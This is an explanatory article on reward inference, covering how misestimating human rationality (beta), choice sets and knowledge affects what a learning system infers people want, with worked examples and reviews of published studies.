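# Overestimating or underestimating people when an AI learns what they want

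## How a learner infers goals from choices, and what it assumes about people

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. The learner is a computer program, such as the controller of a household robot, a film recommender or the training procedure for a language model. It observes people's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make sense of it. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The learner then tries to score well by the rule it has found. Engineers use this method because reward functions are hard to write by hand, and a badly written one can make a machine behave in ways nobody intended.

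*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of inferring goals from choices to control theory in the 1960s. The idea entered AI around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Early versions assumed that people always choose the best option, but most researchers soon moved to a model in which people usually choose the better one. No such model describes a real person exactly. Some of this mismatch, called misspecification, is unavoidable, so designers have asked whether it is safer to underestimate or overestimate how well people choose.

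### From a purchase to a preference

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a supermarket that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking pack that holds more peanuts. A shopper buys the flashy pack. A robot watching may conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts, when in fact the shopper never noticed the cheap one.

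The robot reaches its conclusion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

Here r is a candidate reward function and c is the choice the learner saw. P(r) is the prior, the probability the learner gave r before seeing the choice. P(c | r) is the probability that a person with that reward function would make that choice. The learner multiplies the two for every candidate and rescales the results so they add up to 1 (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"). The outcome, P(r | c), is the posterior.

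To fill in P(c | r) the learner needs a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics:

P(c | r) = exp(beta × r(c)) / (sum of exp(beta × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

C is the choice set, the options the person could have chosen, and r(c) is the score that the reward function gives to option c. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to a power, so a modest lead in reward becomes a large lead in probability. The rationality coefficient, beta, sets how large. At 0 the person picks at random, and as beta grows towards infinity the person always picks the best option. (Some authors use its inverse, which they call temperature.)

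In the peanut example, suppose the learner considers two reward functions and starts with even odds between them. A packaging lover scores the flashy pack 1 and the dull pack 0, and a bargain hunter scores them the other way round. If beta is 1, a packaging lover buys the flashy pack with probability 0.73 and a bargain hunter buys it with probability 0.27, so a single purchase of the flashy pack makes the learner 73% confident that the shopper is a packaging lover. If beta is 5, its confidence rises to 99.3%. If beta is 0, the odds stay even. They also stay even, for any beta, if the learner assumes that the shopper saw only the flashy pack, because then both kinds of shopper were certain to buy it.

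### Where the assumptions about people enter

Beta is the most visible assumption. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work often left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose one value for every kind of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that fixed values remain typical in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. A learner that overestimates beta treats the person's mistakes as evidence of what they want, while one that underestimates it treats deliberate choices as noise.

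The learner also can't infer beta from the choices alone. Doubling every reward and halving beta leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so a careless person with strong preferences looks just like a careful person with weak ones. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the designer needs calibration data unless something else fixes the scale of the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues collected such data by giving people a known reward function to pursue, then fitted beta to what they did.

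A learner judges a person's choice against a choice set, the options it assumes the person had. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, imagine a novice who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The novice wants to keep the cup upright, but at best can avoid spilling more than three quarters of the coffee. If the choice set includes every path the arm could physically follow, the novice seems to have rejected many paths that spill less, and so to want the spill. The learner overestimates people when it includes options they never had, and underestimates them when it leaves out options they had and turned down. If the person does something outside the choice set, the learner can detect that the set is wrong, so Freedman and colleagues study only cases in which the choice looks possible to the learner.

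The learner also assumes a list of candidate reward functions, called the hypothesis space. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because cups should travel close to the table. The robot's candidates do not include distance from the table. Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them, because it only compares candidates with one another, even when none of them fits. Overestimating here means allowing for goals the person would never have, and underestimating means leaving out goals the person does have. The range of goals a person may hold is not strictly an ability, so "more" and "less" apply more loosely here than they do to beta.

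The assumption about knowledge is harder to spot, because the formula has no symbol for it. Scoring an option as r(c) assumes that the person knew what the option would bring. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead uses the score the person expects given their own beliefs, which may be false. In one of its examples, a person takes a long route and ends up at a vegetarian café. One explanation is that the person wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop was closed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) makes the same change for people who rate an AI system's behaviour after seeing only part of it. A learner that overestimates what someone knew mistakes the effects of their ignorance for a preference, and one that underestimates it attributes an informed choice to ignorance.

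People can also not know their own tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. In one of their models, the viewer follows the Boltzmann formula but uses a running estimate of the rewards instead of the true ones, and this estimate improves over time.

### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

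A robot can learn what people want when they demonstrate a task, compare two attempts, push it aside or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers all of these once the designer specifies two things. The first is the set of options the person was choosing from, often without thinking of it as a choice. The second is a grounding function, which translates each option into something the robot could do. This is needed because a reward function scores the robot's behaviour and cannot directly score a push or a sentence.

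In a comparison the options are the two attempts on display, and each stands for itself. With only two options the formula reduces to a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (r(A) − r(B))))

Horter and colleagues give this as the standard form for learning from ratings of language models. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown, and again each stands for itself. When someone corrects a moving robot arm by pushing it, the options are all the pushes they could have given, but each push stands for the path that results if the robot smoothly bends its planned motion to pass through the new position.

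A person with an off switch can press it or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for the robot's motion so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for carrying out the rest of the plan. A press is therefore evidence that the rest of the plan was worse than stopping. The same model covers language. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay put would have said so. The denominator accounts for this because it includes the other instructions the person could have given.

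Because every kind of behaviour is modelled in the same form, the learner can combine, say, a demonstration with a later correction by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate beta for each. The designer supplies both options in a comparison, but has to guess the choice set for most kinds of behaviour, such as demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess may make the inference worse.

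### What beta stands for

The formula can be justified by bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention and so settle for less than the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Jeon and colleagues formalize this by assuming that a person's choices earn, on average, the best available reward minus some shortfall, epsilon. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, so they pick the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, which assumes nothing about the person beyond the shortfall. The result is exactly the Boltzmann formula, and each value of epsilon corresponds to one value of beta. In the peanut example, a beta of 1 means an average shortfall of 0.27 and a beta of 5 means one of 0.007. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another way to derive the formula, in which people always choose what looks best to them but perceive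 each option's value with a random error drawn from a particular distribution.

Both routes leave out a good deal, including systematic bias and learning. When beta is above 0, the formula always makes the better of two options more likely to be chosen, so it cannot represent someone who consistently favours the worse one. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. If that person's reward function ranks daily smoking below abstaining, no positive beta makes smoking the likely choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the formula does not model learning, because a person with fixed beta and rewards keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate.

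### How to measure the damage

Regret is the most practical measure of a wrong inference. It is the reward lost, by the person's true standard, because the learner acted on what it inferred. An error therefore adds to regret only when it changes what the learner does. Suppose the robot now shops for the peanuts itself. If the shopper was really a bargain hunter, buying the flashy pack loses 1 unit of reward, whether the robot was 73% or 99.3% sure of its inference.

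Papers use different baselines, which matters when comparing their numbers. Ghosal and colleagues compare the learner with one that optimises the true reward function. Freedman and colleagues compare it with one that has the right choice set but still has to infer the reward. Regret measured this way can be negative if a wrong assumption happens to lead to better behaviour than the right one.

Two other measures apply directly to the learner's beliefs. Entropy measures how spread out the posterior is, so a confident learner has low entropy whether or not it is right. Low entropy is harmful only when the confidence is unjustified, which is why Jonnavittula and Losey compare the learner's entropy with that of an ideal learner that knows the person's real options. Log loss also depends on whether the learner is right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, define it as the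 negative logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the person's actual reward function, averaged over many simulated people. When the learner's model of the person is correct, this average equals the average entropy. The prior is a natural benchmark, because a learner with a higher log loss than its prior would have done better to ignore the person.

The figures below apply these measures to one purchase of the flashy pack, with natural logarithms and even odds at the start.

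| What the learner assumes | Probability of "packaging lover" | Entropy | Log loss if that is true | Log loss if the shopper is a bargain hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta = 0, both packs seen | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| beta = 1, both packs seen | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| beta = 5, both packs seen | 0.993 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| Any beta, only the flashy pack seen | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

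Which row is best depends on whether one cares about the average or the worst case. In a crowd of shoppers, half of each kind, who see both packs and choose with a true beta of 5, a learner that assumes 5 has an average log loss of 0.04, and one that assumes 1 has an average of 0.32. But the learner that assumes 5 has the higher loss in the worst case, 5.01 against 1.31. The average also depends on the crowd. If none of the shoppers notices the dull pack, they all buy the flashy one, and the learner that assumes 5 averages 2.51 against 0.81 for the learner that assumes 1.

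Researchers on this question use different measures. Ghosal and colleagues, who conclude that overestimating beta is the worse error, rely mainly on regret in simulations, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey argue from entropy and worst cases. Even whether learning is possible can depend on the measure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero as they gain experience. A learner watching such a person can come to match their best action, with a total loss only slightly larger than the person's own. But no method can guarantee to recover the full reward function, because someone who has settled on a favourite may reveal little about how the other options compare.

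Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found a similar difference between the worst case and ordinary cases. They proved that an adversary could construct small biases in behaviour that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

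## The case for assuming people are less reliable than they are

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to measure beta separately for each kind of feedback, and to use a low estimate if they can't. A learner that overestimates people can become sure of the wrong goal after they make a few mistakes, while one that underestimates them mostly stays unsure for longer. Based on the paper's evidence, the second error does less harm to the learner's later behavior.

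### What one mistake does

Suppose a learner gives even odds to two possible reward functions for a person. The true one scores option A one point higher than option B, and the other scores B one point higher than A. If the person picks B by mistake, Bayes' rule gives the true function a probability of 1/(1 + exp(beta)). That is 0.38 if the learner assumes a beta of 0.5, 0.27 if it assumes 1, and 0.007 if it assumes 5. A later choice of A would restore even odds at any of these values, but the learner may have to act before it sees one.

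The person usually chooses correctly, and a learner that assumes a high beta gains more from those choices, but the gains are much smaller than the losses when the person errs. Suppose someone's true beta is 1, so they pick A 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a beta of 1 has an average log loss of 0.58 after one choice. The loss rises to 0.65 if the learner assumes a fifth of the true value, and to 1.35 if it assumes five times the true value. Ignoring the person would give a loss of 0.69. In this example, assuming too low a beta is never worse on average than ignoring the person, but the average loss grows without limit as the assumed beta rises above the true value.

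Beta also changes what counts as evidence when there are many choices. The learner scores each candidate reward function by its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the person's choices. If a candidate puts a gap of D between two options, then

- a choice of the better option adds −ln(1 + exp(−beta × D))
- a choice of the worse option adds −ln(1 + exp(beta × D))

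When beta × D is large, the upper expression is close to 0 and the lower one to −beta × D, so the learner counts only apparent mistakes, each weighted by beta times the reward the person gave up. When beta × D is small, the two expressions are about −0.69 plus and minus beta × D/2, so right and wrong choices count equally.

Suppose a person makes ten comparisons in which the true gap in reward is always 1, and gets nine right. The learner is choosing between the true rewards and the possibility that every option is worth the same to the person. Someone with the true rewards would get nine out of ten right if their beta were 2.2, so 2.2 is the natural value to compare against.

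| Assumed beta | Probability of the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 2.2 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

A learner that assumes less than a quarter of the person's actual reliability still favours the truth by about five to one. If it assumes between four and five times their actual reliability, it becomes almost certain that the person doesn't care, because the single mistake outweighs the nine correct choices.

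### What the propositions establish

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three short propositions. Proposition 1, which would make a low beta look safest, is wrong. According to it, if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever beta the learner assumes, meaning that no other candidate makes the person's choice more probable. If this were true, underestimating a perfect chooser would never favour a wrong candidate over the true one.

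The proof starts from the fact that the chosen option scores at least as high as any other under the true reward function. It then assumes that no other reward function could give the chosen option a higher score, which doesn't follow. It also drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, even though that denominator varies with the reward function. The same proof appears in the paper by Ghosal and colleagues in the 2023 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

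A counterexample needs only two options. Suppose the true reward function assigns 1 to the chosen option and 0.9 to the other, while a rival function assigns them 1 and 0. At a beta of 1, the person's choice has a probability of 0.73 under the rival and 0.52 under the true function. More data makes this worse, because a perfect chooser picks the same option every time, and ten such choices are about 27 times as probable under the rival. The proposition holds at the extremes. At a beta of 0 all candidates tie, and as beta grows towards infinity both probabilities approach 1.

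Assuming a low beta can therefore cause harm even when people choose perfectly. The learner expects mistakes, sees none, and infers that the gap in value between the options must be large. Both candidates rank the options the same way, so this does no harm until the learner has to trade the gap off against something else. If choosing the better option means losing 0.5 in some other respect, a learner that has inferred the rival candidate will give up 0.5 to gain 0.1.

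*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) finds that a less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one. If a teacher never errs, their choices reveal only which option is better, but occasional mix-ups between options of similar value also reveal how close those values are. The learner can infer the size of the difference from the rate of mistakes only if it has roughly the right beta, the parameter for how reliable the teacher is.

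According to Proposition 2, the learner grows more confident as its assumed beta rises. The proof only compares a beta of 0 with the limit at infinity, so it doesn't cover the values in between. Confidence does rise steadily in the single-mistake example. But in the counterexample, which starts from even odds, the rival's probability is 0.58 at a beta of 1 and 0.62 at 3, then falls back to 0.50 by 50. The claim fairly describes what happens when candidates disagree about which option is best, but it doesn't always hold.

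Proposition 3 is sound, and most of the argument rests on it. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the true reward function gives to that choice is at most exp(−beta × the reward forgone). This bound shrinks exponentially as beta rises. But it is loose when the person narrowly misses the best of many options, and the probability can then rise with beta at first. Suppose there are ten options, one worth 1, one worth 0.9 and eight worth nothing, and the person picks the one worth 0.9. The true reward function gives that choice a probability of 0.10 at a beta of 0, 0.19 at 1 and 0.37 at 5. The probability becomes very small only at much higher betas, reaching 0.007 at 50. A high beta is therefore most dangerous when people's mistakes forgo a lot of reward, and it can help when they choose something close to the best of a long list.

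Besides lowering beta, Kaufmann and colleagues describe another way to soften the penalty, which is to assume the person has a fixed probability of answering wrongly, however large the gap between the options. In the single-mistake example, suppose the learner assumes a beta of 5 but allows a 10% chance that the person answered at random. The learner then gives the truth a probability of 0.056 instead of 0.007, and still draws firm conclusions from consistent behaviour.

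### Simulated people

Ghosal and colleagues tested their advice mainly in gridworlds, simulated maps on which an agent moves from square to square. Each map was 10 squares by 10, with squares of four colours and a goal in the bottom-right corner. A reward function assigned a value to each colour, and the learner chose among 1,000 candidate functions, all with the same overall size. Without that restriction, the learner can offset a wrong beta by rescaling the rewards, which is why *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats the Boltzmann-rational model as robust to any error in beta.

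The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of paths, or looked at the robot's planned path and chose where the robot should stop. The learner received five pieces of feedback of one kind, then acted on the average of its posterior. One version of the learner always assumed a beta of 1, another used a value fitted to earlier feedback, and an "oracle" version knew the true value. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as possible and 1 means doing no better than moving at random.

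The default learner, which assumed a beta of 1, did much worse than the other two when people's true beta was well below 1, but all three did about equally well when it was above 1. Noisy people give poorer feedback to any learner, but the oracle faced the same noise, so the gap between the oracle and the default learner is due to the wrong assumption.

Underestimating beta did hurt when Ghosal and colleagues measured how far the inferred reward values were from the true ones. They attributed this different result to reward errors that don't change the learner's behaviour. This fits the counterexample above, in which the learner gets the order right but the size of the gap wrong. It also means that low regret on one map is weak evidence that the learned rewards would work well in a different setting, where the trade-offs may change.

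They then simulated people with systematic biases as well as random noise:

- Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards.
- People with what the researchers call extremal bias judged a path by its most intense moments.
- Optimists overrated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underrated it.

These people all had a beta of 1, so the default learner assumed the right amount of noise. But they acted on a distorted view of the rewards, so no positive beta described them exactly. Fitting beta to their demonstrations reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias. It did not help with optimism, where the best-fitting beta varied widely between reward functions. For people who were both myopic and extremal, average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted beta and 0.05 for an oracle that knew the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the gap between the fitted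 learner and the oracle could be due to chance here. The gap was large in many other cases, because adjusting a single number cannot replace modeling a systematic bias.

How much fitting helped also depended on the kind of feedback. It helped substantially when myopic people compared paths, but the improvement was slight and statistically insignificant when they chose stopping points. Fitting also helped with myopia and extremal bias in a simulated car on a three-lane road.

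Most of these experiments varied the people and kept the assumed beta at 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested more directly which way to err by varying the assumed beta for the same people, using myopic demonstrations. Lowering the default beta from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of the fitted learner and the oracle, and raising it to 5 made them worse. This supports their advice, although the test covers only one bias and two alternative values.

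Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They chose four values of beta that produced clearly different behaviour in gridworlds, from random to optimal. They then trained their learner on each kind of demonstrator under each of the four assumed values, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. They measured how much less probability the learner gave to the best action than the demonstrator did. Overall, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability worked better than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one.

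That last result is surprising because, with exact Bayesian inference and a correct prior, no wrong beta can beat the true one on average log loss. The advantage probably comes from the measure or from approximations in the method. A practical learner has to use approximations anyway, and here they also favoured underestimating beta. But the finding covers only slight underestimation, so it does not support pushing beta towards 0, where the learner would learn nothing.

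### Fitting beta by calibration

Ghosal and colleagues see a low beta as a fallback for designers who can't estimate the real one. A designer can estimate beta from the choices people make when pursuing a reward function the designer already knows. Beta is then the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula, so the designer picks the value that makes those choices most probable. For the ten comparisons in the earlier example, that value is ln(9), or about 2.2.

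In the simulations, the researchers used four randomly chosen reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. From these 20 pieces, they estimated beta with an average error of only about 0.05 for demonstrations and stops and 0.06 for comparisons. The simulated people followed the formula, so beta was easier to fit than it would be for real people.

The researchers also tried the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person worked with five reward functions, shown on screen as a value for each colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each function. Demonstrating was deliberately hard. The interface ran at six steps a second, and if the person pressed no key, the agent kept sliding in its last direction. For comparisons, people could take as long as they liked, and they saw both paths and a count of the time spent on each colour.

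The researchers tested the learner on each reward function using a beta fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four, for 35 trials in all. The fitted beta beat the default of 1 when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the evidence was stronger when the learner could choose between asking for demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). The researchers note that people answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so modelling their mistakes could help less.

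The study shows that fitting can help with real people, but it is weak evidence for assuming people are less reliable than they are. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not independent, and the p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study was also designed to compare a fitted value with a default, not overestimates with underestimates of the same size.

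Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration also has a practical weakness, because it assumes that a designer can get someone to pursue an assigned goal. They cite work in which this kind of calibration succeeded in a driving simulator, but expect it to be difficult elsewhere. People may also pursue their own goals more or less carefully than assigned ones, in which case the fitted beta would be wrong for their own.

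Several methods estimate reliability without an assigned goal. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) uses the rate at which someone picks the worse of two items. The log odds of picking the better item equal beta times the reward gap, so if everyone compares the same pair, the learner can put their betas on a common scale. Recovering the actual betas also requires the size of the gap. *Relatively Rational* likewise estimates both the rewards and the ratios between people's betas from comparisons alone.

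*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also estimates the rewards together with each worker's reliability, which ranges from 1 for a worker who follows the standard comparison model, through 0 for a spammer who answers at random, to −1 for someone who reliably gives the wrong answer. Such methods can identify careless workers and give their answers less weight. But they take the overall level of beta from a convention or outside information, so a designer still needs some calibration to know whether the group as a whole is more or less reliable than assumed.

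### How beta affects which questions to ask

Many learners choose what to ask for next instead of taking whatever feedback they get. The assumed beta then affects both which question the learner asks and how it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues had their learner pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which measures how far the answer should shift the posterior on average. To calculate this, the learner has to predict how the person will answer, which requires a beta.

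Demonstrations, in which a person picks one path out of all the possible ones, were the most informative kind of feedback only when people were reliable. When people had the same low beta for every kind of feedback, comparisons gave more information. The researchers explain this with a simple model in which most options would tell the learner little and a few would tell it a lot. A careless person who is free to demonstrate anything will probably choose an uninformative option. With a comparison, the learner can offer two of the informative ones, so even an unreliable answer gives it useful information. In their numerical example, demonstrations become more informative than comparisons at a beta of around 1.

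This means underestimating people can do harm that doesn't arise when the learner simply receives feedback. In one experiment, the simulated people had a beta of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. These people were very good at comparisons, so the learner should have asked for those. But it underestimated their reliability at comparisons by a factor of ten and overestimated it at demonstrations by the same factor, so it asked the wrong kind of question. The researchers also tried giving the learner the correct betas only for choosing questions or only for interpreting answers. In this case, correct betas mattered more for choosing questions.

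Correct values for interpreting answers mattered more when the default learner assumed a beta of 10 and people's true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Demonstrations were the most reliable feedback, and the default learner mostly asked for them even without the correct values. Its main problem was that it treated the answers as more reliable than they were. In another case, the default again overestimated every kind of feedback, but comparisons were the most reliable. Correct values for choosing questions were then very important, and wrong values for interpretation did more damage than in the experiment with a default of 1.

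Assuming a low beta for everyone would not solve the problem of which kind of feedback to ask for. Comparisons are more informative at low values, so a learner that assumes everyone is careless will tend to ask for them, whoever it is dealing with. That would have suited the people whose beta for demonstrations was 0.1, but not someone who demonstrates well. The learner needs to know the relative reliability of each kind of feedback, which a general rule to err low doesn't provide.

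Ghosal and colleagues criticise the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, because the best order depends on the person. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) report in *MAVRL* that most work combining several kinds of feedback still uses demonstrations mainly as a starting point. Beta also affects whom to ask. In experiments by Barnett and colleagues, a learner that knew each teacher's beta and picked the most informative teacher for each question did better than one that always asked the most reliable teacher.

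Errors in beta don't always spoil the choice of questions. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system that selects which pairs of answers to compare and which of 20 simulated teachers to ask. The teachers' true betas ranged from 0 to 2, and the researchers added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the values the system used for selection. Its performance stayed stable, even though some of these errors were larger than the true values. But the experiment tested only overestimates, and every question was a comparison, so the system could not ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

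## The case for assuming people had few options and were not trying to teach

Even when a designer gets beta right, the robot can still misread people. It may assume they had options they did not have, or that they were trying to teach it when they were only doing the task. In both cases, it infers too much from what they did not do. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore advise designers to err towards assuming that people had few options. Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that it is safer to assume people were not trying to teach.

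### When a limitation looks like a wish

The novice in Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example wants to keep the cup upright, but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. Suppose the robot arm could follow five paths, which spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the coffee. The robot considers two reward functions equally likely. One subtracts the fraction of coffee spilled from the score, and the other adds it. The novice demonstrates the 75% path, and the robot assumes a beta of 5.

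| Paths the robot thinks the novice could choose | Probability of "keep it upright" after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.08 | 0.0006 |
| 75% and 100% (the truth) | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Only the 75% path | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A robot that assumes all five paths were available concludes that the novice wanted a spill. Repeating the demonstration makes this worse, because the novice runs into the same limit each time. A robot that knows the novice's real options draws the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. Lowering beta only makes the first robot take longer to become confident, because with the full list of paths it favours spilling at any beta above 0.

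According to Jonnavittula and Losey, inverse reinforcement learning traditionally counts every path the robot could physically follow as an option. People also tend to overlook what others had to choose from. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports six experiments with 10,092 US adults. Someone who chooses from a larger set is more likely to find an option they like, but participants consistently underestimated this effect when predicting how much another person liked their choice. The error shrank when the researchers drew attention to the number of options.

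### The worst case for a list that is too short or too long

Jonnavittula and Losey prove their main results by assuming that the person always picks the best option they have (beta tends to infinity), that no two paths have the same reward, and that the robot's assumed choice set includes the path the person demonstrated. The last assumption is easy to satisfy because the robot has seen that path.

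Under these assumptions, the Boltzmann formula gives the demonstration a probability of 1 if a candidate reward function ranks the demonstrated path above every other assumed option, and 0 if it doesn't. The robot discards every candidate for which the probability is 0.

Suppose the assumed choice set is too small, so it leaves out some of the person's real options but adds none.

1. By the true reward function, the demonstrated path is the best of everything the person could do.
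2. Every option on the robot's list is something the person could do.
3. No option on the list therefore beats the demonstrated path, and the true reward function passes the test.

The true reward function gives the demonstration a probability of 1, and no candidate can give it more, so Bayes' rule never lowers the true function's probability below its prior. In the extreme case, the robot assumes the demonstrated path was the person's only option. Every candidate then gives that path a probability of 1, and the robot learns nothing.

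If the list is too long, it may contain a path that the person would have preferred but could not produce. The true reward function then ranks that path above the demonstration and fails the test. If the only candidate that ranks the demonstration first is a wrong one, the robot becomes certain of it. In the coffee example, that candidate could be a wish to spill exactly three quarters of the cup. Further demonstrations can't undo the mistake, because the true reward function now has a probability of 0.

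If the two candidates in the table are the only ones, the test discards both, because neither ranks the 75% path first. The Boltzmann formula still gives an answer: as beta grows, it favours the candidate under which the person's choice fell least short of the best option. The demonstration is 0.25 short of the best path for someone who wants spills and 0.75 short for someone who wants the cup upright, so the robot becomes certain that the novice wants spills.

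Jonnavittula and Losey also describe the two errors in terms of confidence. They call a robot risk-seeking if its posterior has lower entropy than that of an ideal robot that knows the person's real options, and risk-averse if it has higher entropy. Assuming a longer list of options can only rule out more candidates. If all candidates start with equal probability, ruling out more of them lowers the entropy, so overestimating options makes the robot risk-seeking. (This can fail with an unequal prior. If three candidates start at 90%, 5% and 5%, eliminating the first leaves even odds between the other two, which raises the entropy.) *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. A more restrictive assumption about the person, such as that they act optimally, leaves fewer possible reward functions. This reduces the uncertainty that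 a designer can measure, but risks a larger error that the designer can't see.

The guarantee for short lists covers the probability of the true reward function, but not regret. Suppose a robot gives 30% to the true reward function, 30% to a harmless candidate that calls for the same action, and 40% to a rival that calls for a different one, so it initially favours the right action. If a short list eliminates the harmless candidate but not the rival, the true reward function rises to 43%, but the rival rises to 57% and the robot switches to the wrong action. Freedman and colleagues, who measure regret, advise assuming many options instead.

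The propositions also cover only lists that either leave out things the person could do or include things they couldn't, not both. A real robot's list may do both, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also fails if people make mistakes, because they may then choose a path that is worse than another on even a short list.

### Building a list from the demonstration

A robot could avoid guessing by counting only the paths a person has actually shown, and waiting for more. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this may take far too long, because people demonstrate what they want and rarely show the bad paths they could also have taken. If a person has n possible paths and rewards run from 0 to 1, the probability that N demonstrations include a given path with a reward of 0 is at most

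1 − ((n − 2 + exp(beta)) / (n − 1 + exp(beta)))^N

Suppose the novice can only tilt the cup or flip it over completely, and has a beta of 5. After 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen the cup flipped.

The robot instead has to imagine alternatives. Jonnavittula and Losey's method starts with the demonstrated paths and adds others that are similar to them or simpler to produce. They propose three ways to generate these:

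- Noisy alternatives add small random deformations to the path, as if the person had nudged the joystick the wrong way.
- Sparse alternatives stay close to the path but need less input. The robot searches for the inputs that minimise the squared distance from the demonstration plus λ times the square of the total input.
- Consistent alternatives also stay close to the path, but the person changes their input less. Here the robot minimises the squared distance plus λ times the sum of the squared changes in input from one moment to the next.

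λ (lambda) sets how much weight simplicity gets relative to similarity. The robot adds the new paths to the choice set and applies Bayes' rule as usual. In the coffee example, the simpler paths spill more than the novice's path, so the novice seems to be trying to keep the cup upright. The robot can then infer a goal that no demonstration achieved, and carry the coffee better than the novice could.

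This approach works by assuming that people's demonstrations are close to the best they can do. That gives novices the benefit of the doubt, but it can mislead the robot about experts. Suppose an expert could hold a jug upright but deliberately holds it at a slight angle. If the robot compares their path only with clumsier ones that tilt the jug further, it may conclude that they wanted the jug upright.

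### Four simulations and ten users

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated people with various values of beta, each with a built-in handicap:

- In Lavaworld, the person steers a point towards a goal while avoiding lava, but sees only a limited area around the point.
- In Cartpole, they balance a pole on a moving cart, but can change their input only so often.
- In Lander, they land a craft on the Moon with the same restriction.
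- In Swarm, they guide three race cars through an obstacle course, but control only one car at a time while all three keep moving.

The researchers compared their method with three others. One robot had access to the person's real options, another assumed the person could produce any path, and a third used only noisy alternatives. The new method used the simulated people's flawed demonstrations to recover what they wanted. The robot that assumed any path was possible was overconfident compared with the one that had the real options. Both robots that used generated alternatives were more cautious. These results matched the predictions about confidence, even though the simulated people were not perfectly rational.

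The researchers then recruited 10 Virginia Tech students, with an average age of 22, to operate a seven-jointed robot arm with a two-axis joystick. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks. In the first, they dropped rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate around the obstacle, but the students could control only the position of its hand. In the second, they stacked a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, they carried coffee with an arm that tilted the cup whenever it moved across the table.

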